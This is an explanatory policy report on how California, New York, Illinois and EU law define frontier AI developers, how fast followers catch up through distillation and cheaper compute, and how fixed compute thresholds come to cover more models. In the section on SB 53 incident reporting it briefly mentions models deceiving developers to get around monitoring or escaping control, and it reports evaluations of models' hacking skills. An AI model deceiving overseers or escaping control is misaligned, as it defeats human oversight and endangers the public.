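# Who counts as a frontier AI developer as the frontier moves: definitions, fast followers and safety duties

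## What frontier status is and what duties come with it

A frontier AI model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains one. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made this a legal category. Companies in that category have duties to the authorities and the public that most software companies do not, such as publishing safety plans and promptly reporting serious incidents. Frontier status means being classified this way, whether by statute or voluntarily.

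But as the frontier moves, other developers tend to match each new model within months of its release, often with less computing power and money, and some make their models free for anyone to download. Those who wrote rules for the first few companies then have to decide whether the rules should also cover the newcomers, whether they should still cover the original models, and who is responsible for an ability that has become common.

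### Foundation models, compute and weights

The American state laws build on the term "foundation model". SB 53, California's frontier AI law, defines this as a model that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks (statute text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The models behind ChatGPT and Claude meet this definition, but a program that only reads X-rays does not.

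Training such a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the output is good. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten. 10^26 operations is a hundred trillion trillion, and 10^27 is ten times as many. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the practical reasons lawmakers like this measure. Capability tends to rise with compute, regulators can verify the figure, and developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know in advance whether a rule will apply. The weakness is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either proxy can be inaccurate.

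Many leading developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. This makes a large difference for safety rules, because a company that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for misuse, cut off customers or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

### Where the category came from

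Lawmakers wanted a term for a small group of models because the most advanced ones are hard to predict. *Legal Considerations* explains that people expect these models to be capable across many tasks and to have abilities that nobody can readily foresee before development or even know immediately afterwards. Some of those abilities may be dangerous. Applying the same rules to every AI company would burden thousands of firms whose products pose no such problem, so the rules need a clear boundary. If it were vague, some companies would comply unnecessarily and others would break the law without knowing it.

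*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, helped bring the term "frontier" into policy. It used the term for highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Three months later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which called much the same group "dual-use foundation models" and defined them by the dangers they posed, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction or enabling powerful cyberattacks. The order also included a temporary definition based on training compute. Until the Commerce Department replaced it, developers had to report on any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data.

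President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most state bills still use its placeholder threshold of 10^26 as their reference point, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The problem of followers came up early, in California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute, so it would have included later developers who reached that level with less. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed this second test and added a cost floor of $100 million, which could only narrow the group covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly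 on the grounds that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it targeted. The deleted test would have partly closed that gap. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) lists other complaints about the bill, including its liability rules, its shutdown requirement and its checks on cloud customers.

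### What a developer with frontier status has to do

SB 53 followed a year later, with lighter requirements and two tiers of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a foundation model above the compute threshold, and a large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The large developers have the heaviest duty, which is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework has to describe how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does to reduce the risk, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the law lets the company choose the standards and methods but holds it to what it has written. A company that changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

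Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

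A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe incident reporting as a duty of large developers, but the statute's wording covers every frontier developer. The fines they describe, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so small frontier developers have duties but face no fine for breaching them.

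Most of this depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers may disregard information that is already publicly accessible, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. On that wording, a follower cannot disregard dangerous advice merely because a rival's model already gives it out.

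New York and Illinois have copied most of this. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. It banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required a yearly outside audit. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version of March 2026 dropped both. The amended version kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the findings. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according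 to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

The EU's AI Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and imposes duties on their developers directly, whereas the states mostly work through the company's own framework. CSIS counts four duties: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating its risks, reporting incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. These are in addition to the technical documentation and copyright policy that the Act requires from every provider of a general-purpose model. A developer must also tell the European Commission when it knows it is building one of these models. The Act covers a wider range of risks than the state laws do, including harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. It states the four duties broadly and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which most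 of the relevant companies have signed.

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027, and the Illinois law's framework and audit duties start a year after that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

In Europe the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Act's rules for certain high-risk systems were postponed, but enforcement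 against model providers went ahead, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers | Under the Code of Practice |
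| Document for each model | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report | Technical documentation |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by type of harm |
| Outside checks | Optional, but disclosed | Optional, but disclosed | Yearly independent audit | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

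Voluntary commitments came before most of these statutes and remain in place alongside them. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, 20 AI companies agreed to adopt similar safety frameworks. According to CSIS, a US federal order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to their models before release.

The duties fall into two kinds, according to their purpose. Duties to investigate require a developer to find out what a model can do and report it, through evaluations, risk assessments and the documents that summarise them. Duties to safeguard require it to prevent or limit harm from a capability it already knows about, for instance with misuse filters or security for the weights. The state laws are specific about investigation and leave most safeguards to the company's framework. The two kinds of duty need not end at the same time,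 because the second developer to reach a capability may have little new to discover about it but still need equally strong safeguards.

### Two findings in one statute

California's legislature addressed both sides of this difficulty in the findings that open SB 53. Finding (k) calls for legislation that keeps up with the frontier and warns the public about grave dangers from the most capable systems, while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In finding (n), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, in which case "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

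Findings (k) and (n) can both apply to the same company. A start-up that matches last year's best model is small and behind the frontier, which are the reasons in (k) for leaving it alone, but its model can do whatever made last year's leader worth regulating. The legislature left this case to a later law, and a year later it remains unresolved. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, includes the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions that California still has to make. It describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. That aim fits (k) fairly well, because most of the new evidence comes from the newest models, but it does much less to address the concern about harm in (n).

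Legislators can define frontier status in three ways. A fixed threshold is a number, such as 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue, that changes only when lawmakers or regulators change it. A relative definition compares a model with the most advanced models of the time. A capability-based definition depends on whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing, regardless of who made it or when. Laws mix these approaches, and each approach raises the questions of when a model enters the category and when it leaves. The second question is easy to forget when the law and all the models it covers are new.

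### Three invented developers

An example with made-up companies and numbers makes the definitions easier to compare. Suppose a single index measures how capable a model is, and a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60. A model that scores 45 has long been on sale, and four releases follow over fifteen months.

| Month | Developer | Score | Training compute (operations) | Yearly revenue | AI spending over three years | Weights |
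|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alder | 62 | 4×10^26 | $8 billion | $20 billion | Closed |
| 9 | Birch | 62 | 1.5×10^26 | $200 million | $1.5 billion | Closed |
| 12 | Alder | 80 | 2×10^27 | $8 billion | $20 billion | Closed |
| 15 | Cedar | 62 | 3×10^25 | $20 million | $300 million | Open |

Alder is the leader, the first developer to reach a given level of capability. Birch is a fast follower, which reaches the same level months later and at lower cost. The delay is called the catch-up lag, and it is nine months for Birch and fifteen for Cedar. Birch matches the best model in the world for three months, until Alder's second release. Cedar never matches the best model, because the top score is 80 by month 15. But Cedar's model is exactly as capable as the one that put Alder past the danger mark, and Cedar trained it with less than a tenth of the compute. It is also the only one of the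 four models that anyone can download and alter.

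## How soon followers reach the same capabilities

Birch and Cedar take nine and fifteen months to match Alder's first model. Real followers have usually been faster. Most estimates from the past year or so put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones, and much of the disagreement arises because researchers used different tests.

Followers with closed models can be even closer to the leader. In March 2026, four American companies were within 25 points of each other on a popular leaderboard where people choose between pairs of answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On that scale, the top company's model would beat the fourth's about 53% of the time. But researchers have mostly measured the lag for open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

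### The newest estimates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index and checks how long ago a closed model first reached an open-weight model's current score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 2026. Two months later it published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from a Beijing company with only $105 million in revenue in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry did the same for Epoch in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The newest count is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

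| Published | Source | Open-weight models | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average of the best | General index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average of the best since January | General index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General; hacking | 6 months; 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
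| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | General | 93 days; 177 days |

CAISI borrows its scoring method, item response theory, from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

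p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty will solve it half the time. CAISI scales the scores so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. Among earlier leading American models, the closest match to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so the lag is given as eight months.

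### Why the estimates differ

CAISI found that the benchmarks DeepSeek chose would give a lag of about two months. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as better at coding than Claude Opus 4.7, but it also scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

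One explanation is that public test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data. Developers may also work hardest on the benchmarks everyone reports, and publish the results that flatter them. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, so it could not pick the flattering ones, but the list could still happen to suit American models. An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, shows the same split, with a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Few benchmarks include every model, so these estimates rely a good deal on case-by-case judgements about whether a missing model might have reached the same score first.

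These estimates can also be wrong because they count from release to release, and a developer may finish a model long before releasing it. If Alder had its first model running privately four months before month 0, and Birch released its own as soon as it was ready, the true lag would be thirteen months, not nine. When leaders keep their best models for internal use, outsiders cannot benchmark them, so the gap between public models is smaller than the real one.

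A follower with a short lag can still be far behind today's leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a personal page that tracks one commercial index, reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model was already at 60. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 index points is likewise about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag matters for a capability-based definition, which depends on how long a follower takes to reach a fixed level, while a relative definition depends on the distance to the current leader.

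Hacking is the dangerous capability with the best evidence. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated company network. Breaking into the network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and CAISI's separate tests found the same. On the network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warned that the figures might not hold, because closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026 that no open-weight model had yet repeated. Barry's longer lag in October fits that warning.

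An average score can also hide a missing skill. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it above GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 got through the whole simulated network once in ten tries. But on a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, it never reached the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. The leading models did this 20 times on average. A follower can therefore match an older leader overall and still lack the particular ability a regulator is worried about, or have that ability when its average suggests otherwise.

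About six months seems a fair central estimate of how far followers trail the frontier on tests they could not prepare for. The best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail it by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

### How a capability gets from one developer to the next

When Alder releases its first model, Birch learns that a score of 62 is possible, which saves it from spending money on doubtful directions. Birch can also read research papers that describe training methods, and open-weight developers often release detailed reports along with models that competitors can study. Cedar could even start from another developer's open weights and skip the most expensive part of training.

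Some of what Birch finds will be algorithms that get the same result with fewer operations. One example is a "mixture of experts", which divides a model into parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time, so each training step takes far fewer operations than the model's size suggests.

Papers leave out a lot, especially failed experiments. Staff who move from a leader to a follower know which ideas didn't work and how to keep a large training run from going wrong. This knowledge can save the follower months, even if the staff bring no documents.

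Better chips, unlike better algorithms, lower the price of each operation without reducing the number of operations that training takes. A follower that benefits only from cheaper chips will therefore spend less than the leader but report the same training compute, while one with better algorithms will spend less and report less compute. The source of the savings thus affects which fixed spending or compute thresholds the follower crosses.

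### How distillation works

Distillation is the most direct route, because the follower trains its own model (the student) on the outputs of the leader's model (the teacher). The follower writes prompts, often hundreds of thousands of them, and collects the teacher's answers, preferably with the working shown. It throws out badly written answers and wrong ones, which it can find by, for example, running the code or checking the final number. Then it trains the student to produce the remaining answers. If the follower has the teacher's weights, it can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word, which carry more information than the text alone.

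Distillation is cheap because the student is trained only on successful solutions, which the teacher's developer has already paid to find. Models learn to solve hard problems partly through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which most attempts fail and the developer rewards the few that succeed.

*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's January 2025 paper, compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek trained one copy by large-scale reinforcement learning and distilled the other, training it on worked answers from R1, its much larger reasoning model. The first copy solved 47% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, and the distilled copy solved 72.6%. Distillation still required a capable model to start from and a stronger one to produce the answers.

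Distillation is limited mainly by its dependence on the teacher model. The student learns best what the follower thought to ask about, so its ability tends to be uneven, and it has nothing to copy beyond the teacher's level. In *On Kimi K3* (July 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Moonshot's model was "somewhat distilled" and probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He guessed that it was six months behind overall, but less far behind in the later stages of training, where distillation helps most, than in the first. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason for the model's weakness on the hardest hacking tasks.

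When a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, its own training run may be small even if the teacher's was enormous. Whether a law covers the student can therefore depend on whether the law counts the teacher's compute.

### How much compute a follower needs

If algorithms improve at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the compute needed to reach a fixed capability:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

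C₀ is the compute needed at the start, t is the time in years, and g is the yearly efficiency gain. If g is 3, the same result takes a third of the compute after one year and a ninth after two.

The best-known estimate of g comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes g a little under 3. The margin of error was wide, with halving times from 5 to 14 months, or a g between about 1.8 and 5.3. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar estimate from the cost of running models. It found that the price of a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3.

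Alder used 4×10^26 operations to reach a score of 62. With g = 3, the formula gives

C(0.75) = 4×10^26 / 3^0.75 ≈ 1.8×10^26 after nine months, and

C(1.25) = 4×10^26 / 3^1.25 ≈ 1.0×10^26 after fifteen.

Birch's 1.5×10^26 is close to the first figure, so ordinary progress in algorithms would explain most of its saving. Cedar used 3×10^25, less than a third of the second figure, so something beyond that progress must also have helped, and distillation is the obvious candidate.

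Real followers look more like Cedar. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, OpenAI used perhaps 6.6×10^25 operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high with about 5.8×10^24 operations, an 11-fold reduction. At g = 3, the formula predicts only a 1.7-fold reduction. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with about an eighth of the compute, while the formula predicts it would need three quarters.

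These examples don't establish that g is above 100. The leaders' figures may be wrong, and a company racing to be first has little reason to economise, so the C₀ it paid is probably well above the minimum needed. Distillation may account for some of the remaining gap. A steady g of 3 therefore describes the general improvement in methods reasonably well but is a poor guide to what the cheapest follower will spend. On these examples, that follower may spend only a sixth or a seventh of what the formula gives.

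### The cost of using a model and the cost of training one

The price of using AI has fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, worked out the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with a newer OpenAI model. Prices fell fastest just after a level of performance was first reached, by a factor of 75 a year. About two years later, they were falling by a factor of 4.7 a year.

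The figure of 13 should not be used as g in the formula, because Roodman and Bye measured what a customer pays to run a finished model. Part of the fall may come from competition cutting into profits. Running costs can also fall because a developer spends *more* on training. A small model is cheap to run, and one way to make it good is to train it on far more data than would be efficient if training were the only cost. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, developers have trained recent open-weight models on about 20 times more data per parameter than a well-known 2022 study described as optimal.

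Cheaper training increases the number of developers who can build a model with a given capability, and so the number a law might have to cover, while cheaper use increases the number of people who can do something with that capability. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's researchers later had GLM-5.3 study published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and it built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each.

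### Why the leaders stay ahead

Followers may never catch up with the leaders for good, even if a capability gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, explains why. It defines compute efficiency as how much performance a developer gets for its money, which depends on both algorithms and hardware prices. When compute efficiency improves, more developers can afford to train a model of a given performance (the access effect). Every developer, including the richest, can also train a better model than before with the same budget (the performance effect).

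The example shows both effects. Birch and Cedar reach 62 with less compute than Alder needed, which is the access effect. Alder uses five times as much compute for its second model as for its first. If it has the same improved methods, with g = 3, each operation does as much as three did a year earlier, so the second model gets the equivalent of 15 times the first model's compute. Its score of 80 is due partly to the performance effect and partly to the extra compute.

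Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors in compute will tend to find new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that governments should use the time before others get them to prepare. AISI likewise treats the lag in hacking capabilities as time for defenders to use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without the safeguards. This reasoning assumes that the largest investors also have access to the better methods, which they usually do when the methods are public, and that extra performance continues to matter. Once a model is good enough to do a particular kind of damage, a rival's better model does not make it harmless, although the better model may help with defence.

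### What could lengthen the lag

Chinese developers have much less computing power than US developers. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that one of China's largest AI data centres, which runs on Huawei chips, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world. Many Chinese companies have got round the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which US export rules had not stopped.

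A new US rule is meant to close that route. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Moonshot loses this access completely, it expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

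Slower releases would leave a developer further behind between releases even if each new model were as good as before. A developer that is six months behind on release day is about twelve months behind just before its next model comes out if it releases every six months, and about eighteen months behind if it releases once a year. Moonshot's new models would probably also be weaker, since it would have less compute for experiments and for the final training run.

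The rule is too recent for anyone to measure its effect, but there are reasons to expect the effect to be limited. The rule doesn't affect followers in other countries, such as Amazon, whose open-weight Ergo is on Raschka's list, or weights that people have already downloaded. It should also delay the newest capabilities more than older ones, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling while the restriction stays the same. A Chinese developer with too few chips to match Alder's second model might still have enough to match its first.

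Leaders can slow followers down. They can publish less, hide their models' reasoning to leave less to distil, and block accounts that appear to be collecting answers in bulk. They can also keep their strongest models private so that followers cannot distil them, although public benchmarks will then understate the gap. Even if the lag in months stays the same, the gap in capability can grow. Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models had been, but added that "the months are denser now", since leaders were improving more in each one.

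## Fixed thresholds of computing power and company size

Cedar matched the capability of Alder's first model with less than a tenth of the training compute, so a law with a compute threshold may cover Alder but not Cedar. Most of the laws in force nevertheless set a fixed compute threshold, and the American state laws add a second threshold for company size.

### Why lawmakers count operations

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for compute. They consider it the best available measure for identifying models that deserve a closer look, largely because developers can know it before training starts and outsiders can check it.

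A developer can work it out on paper. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8×10^25 operations, the same figure that Epoch AI lists.

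An outsider can estimate a similar figure from the hardware. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9×10^20 in a week. Ten thousand of these chips would need about a year at full speed to reach 10^26. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm the rough total without seeing the model's design or training data.

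Measures other than compute are available later or are easier to manipulate. A developer can count a model's users only after release, and can test its capabilities only once the model exists. A developer might also adjust its score on one benchmark to avoid being covered by a law, without making the model much less useful. Compute is harder to manipulate this way, because using less of it with the same methods usually produces a weaker model.

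Training with more compute also costs more. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the chips for a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups. This was the main argument of Transformer's autumn 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. It argued that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin small companies, and that most of the tests would be on models nobody expects to be dangerous. A compute threshold identifies the few models worth testing, and regulators can then base any restrictions on the results.

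The protection for small companies weakens as computing gets cheaper, though. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $32 million two years later.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is only a "very crude proxy for risk", partly because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. They therefore recommend using compute only as a first filter, to identify which models a developer must examine and report on. They would base most safeguards on the results of that examination. They accept that a few precautions, such as strong security, might start at the same compute threshold, provided that a developer can drop any that turn out to be unnecessary.

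### The lines at 10^25 and 10^26

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this presumption, but the European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and don't let developers above it argue that their models are harmless.

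Neither the EU nor the White House based the threshold it chose in 2023 on evidence that models become dangerous at that point. The largest training run that year, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5×10^25 operations. The EU's threshold of 10^25 was a fifth of that total, and the White House's threshold of 10^26 was twice that total. The first model known to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, sixteen months after the executive order that introduced the number.

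The result also depends on which operations count. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts those used to make the model more capable before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, and fine-tuning is shorter, later training on selected material. SB 53 likewise counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

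Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used for pre-training, which was reasonable in the summer of 2024. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and no more than 14% for any large model they knew of. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model many times, and each new version would need a new calculation. But in September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and developers have since put far more compute into the reinforcement learning that produces them. Counting only pre-training would now miss a good deal of compute, so the legislators' broader total is the better measure.

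SB 53 counts the training that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", but its wording does not make clear whether a company that builds on someone else's open weights must also count the compute used to train them. If it must, a start-up could become a frontier developer by spending a few thousand dollars to fine-tune a large enough free model. If not, a follower can start from another company's most expensive work and report only its own compute.

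### How a fixed line comes to cover more models

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 17 months, so companies well behind the leaders will soon be able to reach a threshold that only the leaders could reach when it was set.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They estimated the total computing power that will go into AI and divided it among models of different sizes.

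For the total, they had two estimates of yearly growth. Past data on training suggested a factor of 6.3, and a more detailed forecast based on chip supply and spending suggested 3.4. They gave the second three times as much weight:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1

They assumed that developers would use 40% of this computing power to train released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the next two years, with the rest going to experiments and to running models for customers. They let the year's largest model take between 5% and 50% of the training compute. If its share is low, many companies can have enough compute for a training run of that size, but if its share is 50%, at most two can.

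From 2017 to 2023, models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the year's largest model accounted for about 90% of all training compute, and models in the next tenfold band down accounted for about 9%. Models in the lower band each used about a tenth as much compute, so the two bands contain roughly the same number of models. This explains why the number of models above a fixed threshold grows so steadily. Each time the largest training run grows tenfold, another whole band of models lies above the threshold.

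Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives their middle estimate for the total number of models by the end of each year and the range that contained 90% of the results.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) |
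| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 10 (1 to 20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |

Both the total number of models and the number added each year are rising. On the middle estimate, 22 models cross the European threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and found a similar trend for the American threshold, with about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The exact figures are uncertain, since its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios for the industry's growth gave 10 and 80 models for 2027.

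Kumar and Manning also checked their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within their 90% ranges. This is limited support, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years, and some of the ranges were very wide. For 2023, their range was 36 to 128 models above 10^23 operations, and the true count was 54.

Counting the models is a better check. In its latest published count, from mid-2025, Epoch AI found 33 models at or above 10^25 operations. It thought another 22 were below the threshold but couldn't be sure. There were 4 models at or above it at the end of 2023 and about 24 at the end of 2024. The mid-2025 count was already within the low end of the range given by the first forecast in the table, half a year before that forecast's date. The count is too old to test the forecasts for 2026.

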